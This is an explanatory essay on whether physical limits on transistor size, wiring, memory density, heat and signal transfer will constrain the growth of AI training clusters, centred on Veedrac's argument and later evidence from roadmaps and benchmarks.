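# Whether physical limits on chip size and signal transfer will constrain how large AI training systems can grow

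## The claim and the parts of a training system

An AI training system is a group of computer chips that work together to produce one AI model. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. The largest models require far too much arithmetic for a single chip, so developers divide the work among many accelerators connected by a network, called a cluster. Accelerators are processors for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs. The largest training runs now use more than 100,000 of them. Physics might stop training systems from growing further in two ways. Components can shrink only so far because they are made of atoms. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a wire can carry only so much data, so if a cluster is spread out far enough, its chips sit idle waiting for data.

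Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* gives reasons to think that the computation going into language models may meet "fundamental limits" by the end of this decade. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.) In a well-known reply to this view, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), the forum writer Veedrac argues that physics is a very long way from stopping the growth of AI systems, and that engineering, money and ideas will slow it instead.

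### The argument as premises

Veedrac's essay ranges over memory chips, factory costs and the human brain. Its core comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Components are far from the smallest size that physics allows.
2. Builders can extend a system outward by joining each unit to its neighbours.
3. Signal delay becomes a binding limit only for a computer about the size of the moon.
4. The limits that remain are therefore practical ones, "limits of practice and limits of insight".

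Dojo, a supercomputer Tesla had just announced, illustrates the second premise. It put 25 dies (pieces of silicon carrying circuits) in a five-by-five grid on each tile and linked 120 tiles, with each die wired directly only to its four nearest neighbours. A neural network suits such a grid because its layers run in order, so each layer's output has to travel only to the next tile. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, or roughly one per tile. A model 1,000 times as large might have only ten times as many layers. On a machine with 100 times as many tiles, each layer would then cover about ten tiles, still a small patch of the grid. Tesla's chip later failed, but the argument depends only on the wiring pattern.

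Veedrac says that Moore's law will end, perhaps soon and perhaps suddenly. One reader complained in the comments that the essay hedged so much that it was hard to know what to bet against. Veedrac disputes the inference from "chips will stop improving" to "AI systems will stop growing", and relies mainly on premises 2 and 3 to do so. If transistors stopped shrinking tomorrow, a developer could still buy more of them, provided that the larger machine could keep its parts synchronized.

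The step to the conclusion is less secure, because it requires the first three premises to cover every physical limit that matters. They leave out energy per operation, as Veedrac acknowledged in the comments. The third premise also judges a computer's signal delay against the delay between neighbouring neurons in a brain, but a training run may not tolerate that much delay.

The first premise is also ambiguous, because "far from the smallest size" does not correspond to a single number. In the closing passage, Veedrac writes that we are "not that many orders of magnitude away" (factors of ten) from the smallest components we can build. Yet the essay's own estimates leave room for a reduction of up to 10⁸, or eight orders of magnitude, in atoms per device. Units may partly explain the conflict, since a factor of 10⁸ in volume is a factor of only about 460 in length, which is less than three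 orders of magnitude. The sentence also appears in a series of concessions, just before the argument about the moon that supports the conclusion, so it may simply grant the pessimists more than the earlier estimates do.

### From transistor to site

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Circuits of transistors add and multiply numbers and store bits. A die is a single piece of silicon with such circuits on it. Manufacturers print many copies of a die on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart. They choose very different die areas for different markets. The A14 die in Apple's phones measures 88 mm², while the die in the A100, an Nvidia accelerator of the same period, measures 826 mm².

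The next level is the package, which holds one or more dies, often with memory alongside. Buyers usually mean the package when they say "a chip". Intel designed its Ponte Vecchio accelerator with 41 dies in a single package. A server, also called a node, holds several packages. Servers fit into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person, and cables connect the racks into a cluster.

Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the systems that companies entered in the latest round of an independent benchmark of AI training. Nvidia's largest entry had 10,240 accelerators in 2,560 nodes and 160 racks, or four per node and 64 per rack. Google entered 8,192 of its own accelerators, called TPUs. Hardwareluxx says the work is split this widely because the models often do not fit in the memory of one accelerator or server, and because a run that would take months on a few machines can finish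 in days or weeks on many.

The site is the level above the cluster, and is either a data centre or a campus of them. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had 550,000 GPUs in operation at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. A site with many accelerators is not necessarily a good training cluster. The older Colossus 1 mixes two generations of Nvidia chips, which made it inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, and Musk rented it to the AI developer Anthropic for inference, which means running finished models.

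### What happens in a training step

A training step takes a batch of text through the model and back. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the batch size is the number of tokens that the system processes before it changes any weight. On the way forward, each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights and hands the result to the next layer, until the last one produces predictions of the tokens that follow. The system scores the predictions against the real text. On the way back it works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

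new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here B is the batch size, each g is the gradient from one token, and η is the learning rate, a small number the developers choose.

The sum in brackets is easy to divide, since a thousand accelerators can each compute a thousandth of it. The steps must run in order however many chips are added, because step 501 needs the weights that step 500 produces. Developers can enlarge the batch to need fewer steps, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, explains in a study of scaling to 2030 that the returns diminish past a critical batch size.

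Developers have three main ways to divide a training step. Data parallelism gives each accelerator, or group of accelerators, its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. The copies then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange that sums the partial results and gives each participant the total. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so that several accelerators compute parts of the same multiplication. They must exchange results very frequently to combine these parts throughout the model. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on successive accelerators. Developers feed the batch through in small pieces to keep the later accelerators from sitting idle while the first one works.

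Large runs mix these methods, and engineers put considerable work into overlapping the exchanges with computation. iXBT's *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) describes a recent example. Transfer delays become more noticeable as a cluster grows, so Nvidia's system schedules the exchange of weights separately for each matrix multiplication, rather than for a whole block of the network at once as earlier methods did. This lets the transfers run while the accelerators compute. When Nvidia went from 4,096 to 12,288 accelerators, total speed rose 2.95-fold, or 98.2% of a perfect tripling. Nvidia measured and announced this result itself, using its own two-trillion-weight model, so it probably shows the system at its best. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that communication already stops clusters of this size from working well.

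Two properties of a connection determine how long such exchanges take. Latency is the time that even the shortest message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data the connection carries per second. A van that takes 1,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each across a city in an hour has a high bandwidth, about 44 terabits per second, but even a yes or a no sent this way takes an hour to arrive. Adding a second van doubles the bandwidth without reducing the latency. In a cluster, the all-reduce over a large model's gradients moves a lot of data, so its speed depends mainly on bandwidth, while the speed of a short message that must arrive before the next multiplication can start depends mainly on latency.

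### Three meanings of "size"

"Physical limits to size" can refer to a component, a chip or a whole system. A component's size is the length, area or number of atoms that a transistor or memory cell takes up. A chip's size is the area of its die, or of the several dies in its package. A system's size is the number of accelerators that work on one run, and with it the distance between the farthest two. A limit on one need not limit the others. For example, a cluster can grow a hundredfold even if its dies are already as large as the printing equipment permits. Veedrac's first premise concerns components and the next two concern systems, so evidence that transistors have nearly stopped shrinking is relevant only to the first.

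The size of a training run is something else again. It is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as single multiplications and additions, and it follows from the hardware by a simple product:

FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP per second of each × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a training run uses. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 accelerators for 72 days, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision Meta used, so the cluster could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at full speed. Utilization was therefore roughly 40%. The rest of the capacity was lost to waiting, moving data, interruptions and other overheads.

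### How large the runs are now

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but other runs may have been larger. No comparable public estimate appears to exist for the closed models of 2026, because their developers disclose too little. Where direct evidence is missing, Epoch AI infers the compute of some models from their benchmark scores in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a much less precise method than counting chips and days.

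PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia reported a speed of 1,060 trillion FLOP per second for each accelerator in its 12,288-accelerator test. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would match the estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about 55 days. OpenAI may have trained for a longer or shorter time and at a different rate, so this calculation is a poor guide to Astra's true size, but it casts doubt on whether Grok 4 still holds the record.

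The trend over several years is better established than the latest point on it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Its earlier study of scaling to 2030 put the growth at about four times a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies the size of a run by about 1,000 and the higher rate by about 3,000. The two best-known data points fit the lower rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4 was 25 times as large 28 months later, which is growth of about four times a year.

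Individual models do not follow the curve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times as large as the one before, and that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its first and longest phase of training. Instead, GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains this without reference to physical limits: because of competition, OpenAI was short of time and chose to do more of the later phase of training on a smaller model.

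A shortage of hardware in one place was not the obstacle either. The figure in Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, is per month, which amounts to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 has since reached the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's count. These figures are upper limits on what a site could train, because developers divide their capacity among research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates each developer's total compute, not the size of any one run.

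Training runs have grown through the use of more chips in parallel, better chips and longer training. Smaller components contribute only by making chips better. Economic limits are leaving less room for longer training. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, and that frontier models should reach that length around 2027. Longer training has supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, so developers who want to keep the old pace will have to add chips faster, either by building larger clusters or by joining several clusters into one run.

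## How small transistors and memory cells can get

Veedrac's first premise is that components are still far from the smallest size physics allows. The usual measure of component size is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon. By Veedrac's count, density rose more than 30-million-fold over the fifty years to 2020, doubling about every two years.

### Density and process names

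Every die contains tightly packed circuits and loosely packed ones, so its density depends on what one counts. Intel's Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, gives a formula that averages two standard circuits:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / area of the gate) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / area of the flip-flop)

A NAND gate is among the smallest logic circuits, and a scan flip-flop, which holds one bit between clock ticks, is among the largest. Bohr wants chipmakers to report a separate number for SRAM, the fast memory on the die, because the amount of it varies widely from chip to chip.

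Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process with a length such as "5 nm" or "2 nm", but these names are not measurements. *The Node Is Nonsense* reports that Intel's "22 nm" transistors in 2011 had gates 26 nm long and silicon fins 8 nm wide, and quotes the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini as saying that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". The gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the same distance for the finest wires, are more informative. 3D InCites' *If Not a Node, Then What?* (2020) gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm for "5 nm" chips. Silicon atoms sit roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart, so real transistors are spaced more than a hundred atoms apart, whereas a transistor that actually measured 2 nm would be about eight atoms wide and have little room left to shrink.

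### What stops the shrinking

The gate pitch is a sum of smaller lengths, as SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains:

gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast that engineers from across the chip industry write together. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projected that the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, would stop shrinking at about 38 nm. That distance would consist of a 12 nm gate, a 14 nm contact (where metal meets the transistor) and two 6 nm spacers (the insulation between contact and gate).

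The gate can't get much shorter because the transistor would no longer switch off properly. Current flows through a channel of silicon that the gate opens and closes. In a very short channel, the voltage at the far end starts to open the channel without the gate, and current leaks through. Electrons also behave partly as waves, so each has a small chance of tunneling through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. That chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner.

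Engineers have kept transistors shrinking by wrapping the gate around more of the channel, first on three sides of an upright fin and now on all four sides of a thin sheet. A thinner sheet gives the gate better control of the channel. Lammers, reporting from the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting, describes an Intel transistor with a 6 nm gate and a silicon channel only 3 nm thick. In thinner sheets, electrons scatter off the surfaces and the channel conducts worse. A preview of the same work, quoted in LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM*, calls 3 nm "a practical scaling limit" for this kind of transistor. According to Asterisk, thermodynamics sets a lower limit on gate size, because random heat would flip a silicon transistor with a 4 to 5 nm gate on and off. The article predicts that the industry will reach that size by 2030. Production gates will probably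 stay well above it if IRDS is right about 12 nm.

Variation between devices is a separate obstacle. Machines can etch fins whose widths vary by about 0.6 nm (one standard deviation), or roughly two atoms. A fin narrower than about 3.5 nm risks collapsing during manufacture, so designers have to aim for at least about 5.5 nm to allow for this variation, as Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys told the meeting. Sheets vary in thickness by less than 0.2 nm, because manufacturers grow them in layers. A laboratory can set a record with one good transistor, but each of the large dies in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has 104 billion. IRDS warned that ensuring that every transistor on a large chip works to specification might become impractically expensive before its forecast ends in 2034.

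Wires shrink even less gracefully than transistors. A wire's resistance is

R = ρ × length / (width × height)

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal. If engineers halve all three dimensions, the resistance doubles. In very narrow copper wires ρ rises as well, because electrons bounce off the walls and off the boundaries between copper crystals. Copper also needs a lining to keep it from seeping into the insulator, and that lining doesn't thin in proportion, so it takes up a growing share of the wire. IRDS described the resulting rise in resistance as exponential. It forecast that processor clocks would go from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025 and then fall back to 2.9 GHz by 2034, largely because of the wiring. Packing transistors closer together therefore gives a designer more of them without making each circuit faster.

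Main memory has a limit of its own. A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, and it stores a bit as charge on the capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the capacitor has to hold enough for the chip to read the bit before the next refresh. Its capacitance is

C = κ × ε₀ × A / d

where A is the area of the two facing surfaces, d is the gap between them, κ describes the insulator in the gap and ε₀ is a constant. A smaller cell leaves less floor space, so to preserve A manufacturers build the capacitor upwards as a thin pillar. Veedrac's essay expected pillars about 100 times as tall as they are wide, and IRDS saw similar trouble in d, since a thinner gap leaks more charge. SRAM avoids the capacitor by using six transistors in a loop that keeps refreshing its own state, but it needs far more room. Samuel Moore, in *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, reports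 383 million DRAM cells per mm² for the best technology of 2020. SRAM in the "5 nm" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC managed 32 million bits.

These limits all take effect gradually, and forecasts of where they will stop further shrinking have changed. IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016) expected pitches to stop shrinking around 2024, at a gate pitch of 24 nm. Four years later, IRDS expected this to happen around 2028, at a gate pitch of 38 nm. Skeptics of such forecasts can point to the later date, but the expected minimum pitch also grew, so the industry has postponed the end of shrinking partly by giving up on the smallest sizes.

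### The estimate of atoms per transistor

Veedrac tried to calculate how much room remains. Veedrac calls the figures Fermi estimates, meaning they aim only for the right power of ten.

The starting point is a planar density of 10⁹ transistors per mm², which Veedrac read off the IRDS roadmap for about 2028. Nvidia's 2020 accelerators had about 5 × 10⁷ per mm², so reaching this density would be a twentyfold gain. Each transistor would occupy 1,000 nm², a square with sides of about 32 nm, or 120 atoms. This assumes that the roadmap holds. The figure may also include a little stacking, because IRDS expected that by 2028 manufacturers could place the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other.

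Next, Veedrac stacks 100 such layers, each 40 µm thick, into a block of 30 × 30 × 4 mm:

10⁹ per mm² × 900 mm² × 100 layers = 9 × 10¹³, or about 10¹⁴ transistors

A 40 µm layer is a complete die, ground thin and bonded to its neighbours. The essay supports the idea by citing flash memory, which Intel was then selling with 144 layers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because flash layers are not finished one at a time. According to IRDS, manufacturers lay down all the layers first, then etch holes through the whole stack and fill them, which creates the cells in every layer at once. If they had to finish each layer before starting the next, the cost per bit would begin to rise after only a few layers. Logic circuits have a different pattern in every layer, so they can't be made this way. Stacked flash also uses much larger cells, 100 nm or more across compared with about 15 nm for the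 smallest in single-layer flash, so many of its layers only make up for the lost density.

Veedrac's block avoids the problem of building layer upon layer by using finished dies, but then it saves no silicon. It contains 90,000 mm², more than a whole 300 mm wafer. At the essay's own price of $20,000 per advanced wafer, the silicon would cost about $25,000 before anyone had bonded, powered or cooled it. (Heat in such a stack is a matter of energy per operation.)

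The third step is a division. The block has a volume of 3.6 cm³ and contains about 2 × 10²³ silicon atoms, so each transistor accounts for

2 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁹ atoms

Nearly all of these atoms serve only as mechanical support, because the transistor is in the top fraction of a micrometre of its 40 µm layer.

The last step removes this idle silicon. Suppose that a transistor were as short as it is wide, and that wiring and power took ten times its own volume:

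120 × 120 × 120 × 10 ≈ 2 × 10⁷ atoms

That is a hundredfold improvement without any further shrinking in width. Veedrac concedes that no known technology does this. The factor of ten for wiring is the most doubtful number in the estimate, because it allows each layer only about 0.3 µm of height. According to IRDS, the 10 to 15 levels of metal on a present logic chip are together around 10 µm thick. If every layer of transistors needed that much wiring above it, each transistor would account for about 5 × 10⁸ atoms, and the last step would gain a factor of four instead of a hundred. Stacked layers could share some of their wiring, so the actual gain may be between those two figures.

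The essay then compares its 100-layer block with DNA, which stores a bit in about 50 atoms. An SRAM cell needs several transistors, so a bit in the block would take around 10¹⁰ atoms, and DNA uses about 10⁸ times fewer atoms per bit. This is good evidence that matter can hold information far more densely than chips do, but very little evidence about switching. DNA stores bits passively, and the count of 50 atoms leaves out the enzymes and equipment that write and read the strand. A transistor in a processor has to change state billions of times a second, push current down a wire and block that current when it is off, all of which take material. Veedrac accepts this and says the argument doesn't depend on molecular devices.

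### What has happened since

In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, published late in 2025, Veedrac graded the essay and gave this part mixed grades. The original density chart ended with Apple's M1 of 2020, which had about 134 million transistors per mm². The densest chips on sale five years later had about 180 million, only 35% more. At the historical rate, density would have grown more than fivefold. Veedrac sees "a stark lack of progress", but notes that the M1 was ahead of the trend when it appeared and that TSMC's "2 nm" process was in production but not yet in any product.

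AI accelerators are less dense than the best phone and laptop chips. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors and can't be larger than about 858 mm², the most that a lithography machine exposes at once, so its density is at least 120 million transistors per mm². That is slightly more than double the density Veedrac gave for Nvidia's 2020 generation. The "2 nm" process won't raise density to 10⁹ per mm². TSMC told the 2024 meeting that it increases density by a factor of 1.15 over the previous generation and cuts power by 30%.

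Most of the disappointment came from SRAM. The memory cell in TSMC's second "3 nm" process, N3E, is the same size as the one in its "5 nm" process, although logic kept shrinking. The "2 nm" process brings SRAM to 38.1 million bits per mm², 19% more than "5 nm" about five years earlier. Veedrac writes that the essay should have recognised how critical this would become. Accelerators keep the data they are processing in SRAM, so if it stops shrinking, designers must either give it a larger share of the die or fetch data from outside the die more often.

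DRAM did slightly better than Veedrac had feared, with density doubling about once a decade. The essay had called it "all but inevitable" that some new technology would replace DRAM, and gave the example of NRAM, a carbon nanotube memory whose developer, Nantero, promised 640 million bits per mm² in each layer and up to 128 layers. Four years later, little is heard of NRAM and its rivals, and the most advanced of them, Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint, has been discontinued. The most likely successor is now ordinary DRAM with its cells stacked inside one die. In 2020 IRDS saw "no clear path" to that design, but Veedrac now considers the industry's plan for it increasingly strong. The review's lesson, which applies equally to exotic transistors, is that having ten candidate technologies for a problem helps less than it seems to, because most novel nanotechnologies fail.

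The IRDS roadmap has pushed back its forecast for wires with a half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. IRDS attributes the delay partly to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power lines to the back of the chip, which shrinks a circuit without shrinking its parts. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay means that scaling has plateaued or that engineers keep finding easier gains.

A newer roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, helps answer that question. Designers build logic from standard cells of fixed height, and the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height is a common proxy for the area a circuit needs. The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and cell height for each generation. The last column below converts them to transistor density, assuming a NAND gate has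 four transistors and is three gate pitches wide.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Pitch × height (nm²) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 210 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 260 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 320 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 400 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 500 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 680 |

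Density rises by a factor of 3.25 in about twelve years, doubling roughly every seven years. Even the last generation falls short of the 10⁹ that Veedrac expected by 2028. Using Bohr's full formula would change the densities somewhat, but not enough to reach 10⁹ by 2028. Imec's figures may also be optimistic, since Intel's current 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm, both larger than imec's figures for N2.

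The gate pitch barely shrinks after 2030, so most of the later gain has to come from shorter cells. From A7 onwards, imec expects to shorten cells by stacking transistors. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, the two types of transistor that every logic circuit needs lie one above the other instead of side by side. TSMC has built a working two-transistor inverter, the simplest logic circuit, this way at a gate pitch of 48 nm. Imec treats the CFET as a candidate for production around 2033, five years later than the date IRDS gave in 2020 for this kind of stacking. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes a longer roadmap in which CFETs raise logic density by up to 80%, and channels of two-dimensional materials, only a few atoms thick, follow in 2043. Intel (2023) has shown prototypes of transistors with these channels and presents them as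 a route to gates shorter than 10 nm.

Veedrac's block has a hundred tiers, compared with two in a CFET. It is closer to high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers already make by stacking finished DRAM dies. Those stacks have kept getting taller, but the roadmaps include no comparable stack of processor dies. Veedrac calls the claim that stacking can unlock orders of magnitude "Still too speculative to judge."

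### Density without cheaper transistors

Moore's original observation was about cost. He asked how many components a chip should have to minimise the cost of each, and by that standard a denser chip is not progress if its transistors cost more. A transistor's cost is the price of a square millimetre of finished wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. Asterisk reports that this cost stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen back to about its 2005 level. Hutcheson (2025), a self-described champion of Moore's law for four decades, similarly concludes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the price of wafer area is rising faster than transistor density.

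Experts disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. In a cost model on SemiWiki, the cost of a logic transistor rises at TSMC's "2 nm" process, because that process shrinks circuits so little, and again at the first CFET generation. The same source forecasts a larger shrink in the generation after "2 nm", so the cost may go up and down rather than rise steadily. In 2016 IRDS set the industry a target of making each die 30 to 35% cheaper with each generation, and by 2020 it had cut the target to 15%. Even the lower target assumes that a circuit's area shrinks by more than 30% while the wafer becomes at most 30% more expensive. If density improves by only 15% and the wafer costs 30% more, each transistor costs 13% more.

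One response to these limits is stacking. Asterisk proposed it in 2023, estimating that 3D designs and advanced packaging would raise density at least tenfold by 2030. That now looks far too optimistic, since imec expects logic density to less than double between today's generation and that of 2030. Stacking also does little to reduce cost unless one manufacturing step can form many layers at once. This works for flash and might work for DRAM, but a second tier of logic requires a second round of processing.

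The other reply is to make chips more cheaply. Veedrac notes that television screens have detailed circuitry over a large area but cost a tiny fraction as much per square millimetre as processors, partly because manufacturers can print the circuitry with inkjets. For finer patterns, Veedrac suggests nanoimprint lithography, which presses a stamp into a soft layer instead of projecting light through a mask. Canon has since delivered its first nanoimprint tool, and IRDS reports that the method's defect rate, speed and alignment are improving rapidly. The delivery shows that the method works, but not yet that it makes advanced processors cheaper, and Veedrac called it only plausible.

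This objection is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Accelerators improved enormously between 2020 and 2025, while the best available transistor density rose by a third. According to Veedrac's review, the gains came partly from designers devoting more transistors to matrix arithmetic, and were so large that any effect of density is too small to distinguish from noise. Buyers will also pay more per transistor if the new ones use less power. More expensive transistors do make a large training system more expensive, but that is a financial constraint rather than a physical one.

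### The room left on each measure

Planar density has little room left to grow. The densest chips in late 2025 have 180 million transistors per mm². Imec's roadmap leads to roughly four times that by 2038, partly by stacking transistors in pairs. A fourfold increase in density is equivalent to halving each transistor's length and width. On this measure, Veedrac's closing concession is correct and, if anything, too mild.

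Stacked density has no known physical limit near current levels. IRDS found no hard limit on the number of layers even in flash, only growing stress in the wafer and deeper holes to etch. A hundredfold gain is therefore possible in principle, but for logic the evidence so far is limited to laboratory circuits with two tiers. Cost and heat will probably limit stacking long before geometry does.

Measured by atoms per device, chips have the most room to shrink, but this measure is the least useful guide. With today's best density and a die ground down to 40 µm, each transistor accounts for about 10¹⁰ atoms. Veedrac's compact transistor would use about 500 times fewer, or 20 times fewer if the wiring stays as thick as it is now. The first premise is true in this sense, but nobody has a manufacturing process that can achieve most of that reduction. Until someone does, training systems will have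 to grow mainly by using more silicon, and each added square millimetre needs power.

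## How little energy a computation can use

A chip turns all the electrical power it draws into heat. None of the energy stays behind in the answer, so a cluster that draws 100 megawatts also has to shed 100 megawatts. Its speed is

FLOP per second = power in watts × FLOP per joule

which leaves two ways to go faster: put more power through the machine, or spend less energy on each operation. Energy may well bind before size does, since a chip can overheat long before its designers run out of room to shrink its parts.

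### Why denser chips run hotter

For decades, shrinking transistors didn't make chips hotter. To switch a transistor, a circuit charges and discharges a small capacitance C at a voltage V, turning about CV² joules into heat each cycle. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out that if engineers shrink every length and lower the voltage by the same factor, the drop in energy per switch exactly offsets the extra transistors and the faster clock. This rule, called Dennard scaling, failed in the mid-2000s, when voltage stopped falling along with size.

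| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage and clock held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (CV²) | ÷ s³ | ÷ s |
| Switches per second | × s | unchanged |
| Transistors per mm² | × s² | × s² |
| Heat per mm² | unchanged | × s |

With voltage and clock fixed, doubling the density raises the heat from each square millimetre by about 40%.

Leakage limits how far a chip's voltage can be lowered. At room temperature, the current through a transistor falls at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. A chip that runs on a very low voltage has room for few such drops between "on" and "off", so its idle transistors keep conducting. Processors still need about 0.7 volts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites measurements showing that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years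 after that. The slower rate gives a 3.6-fold gain over five years, compared with tenfold at the earlier rate.

Heat is also the main problem with Veedrac's block of 100 stacked logic layers. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts. If the block's 9 × 10¹³ transistors switched as often, at the same energy per switch, it would draw nearly 800 kilowatts in a volume of 3.6 cm³. Cooling it with water that warms by 40 °C would take a flow of almost five litres per second. Even if the water could flow through the whole 30 × 4 mm side of the block, it would need to move at about 40 metres per second. Veedrac's claim that cooling channels inside the stack could easily handle the heat is believable for stacked memory, where only a few cells are active at any moment, but not for a hundred layers of busy logic at today's energy per switch. With switches 200 times as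 efficient, the block would draw about 4 kilowatts, which is still a lot for its size but no longer absurd.

### The argument over power in the comments

Readers argued at length in the comments about the essay's omission of energy efficiency before Veedrac added a note conceding it. The reader who had complained about the essay's hedging argued that power was already the main constraint on new accelerators. On this view, extra transistors are of little use unless each one also uses less energy, because a chip at its power limit has to leave the extra ones switched off, which engineers call dark silicon. The reader pointed out that Nvidia could not sell a consumer graphics card that drew 3 kilowatts, and that even 350 watts had been a big step.

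Veedrac replied that this conflated two limits, the power a system can obtain and the heat it can get rid of, and that accelerators had not fully reached either. Nvidia's desktop cards use so much power that doubling it adds much less than double the speed, and halving it slows them only a little. The company sells the same dies in laptops, where they run slower but do more work per joule. A designer with twice the transistors could therefore run them all at lower power and more efficiently.

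The reason lies in the formula for switching power:

power = (share of transistors switching) × C × V² × clock rate

A slower clock lets a chip run on a lower voltage. If both could be halved, power would drop to an eighth and the energy per operation to a quarter. Two such chips would then match the original's speed on a quarter of its power. Real chips save less, because leakage limits how far the voltage can drop. Veedrac accepted that there was "only so much room" for such savings and that exponential growth would soon use it up. The method also needs more chips to do the same work, and the cost per transistor is no longer falling.

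The evidence on cost supports Veedrac. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in August 2023, and that the electricity to run it for five years would cost about $3,000. Engineers can also now remove more heat from one package. The reader gave 250 watts for the A100, although it also came in a 400-watt version, and its successor draws 700 watts. But the reader was right about what matters most to designers, and made a forecast that still looks sensible, which was that by 2028 better transistors might double the number of operations per joule and better circuits for low-precision arithmetic might increase it fivefold. Veedrac also called it "totally reasonable" that energy production would eventually limit computing, so the two disagreed mostly about when that would happen.

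### The Landauer limit

Physics puts a floor under the energy of ordinary computation. Rolf Landauer, also of IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The simplest derivation uses a box that contains a single gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half the bit is 1. To erase the bit means to set it to 0 without knowing what it was. A piston can do this by pushing the molecule into the left half, whichever side it started on. A gas of one molecule in a volume V at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the piston's work is

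W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the volume to the full volume, = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up with the same average energy as before, because the box stays at a constant temperature. All the work must therefore leave as heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature,

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Ho and colleagues give the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties in their estimate. At the correct limit of kT ln 2, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Present chips are far from this limit. The first two columns below give rough energy figures collected by Ho and colleagues, and the third compares them with the limit.

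| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
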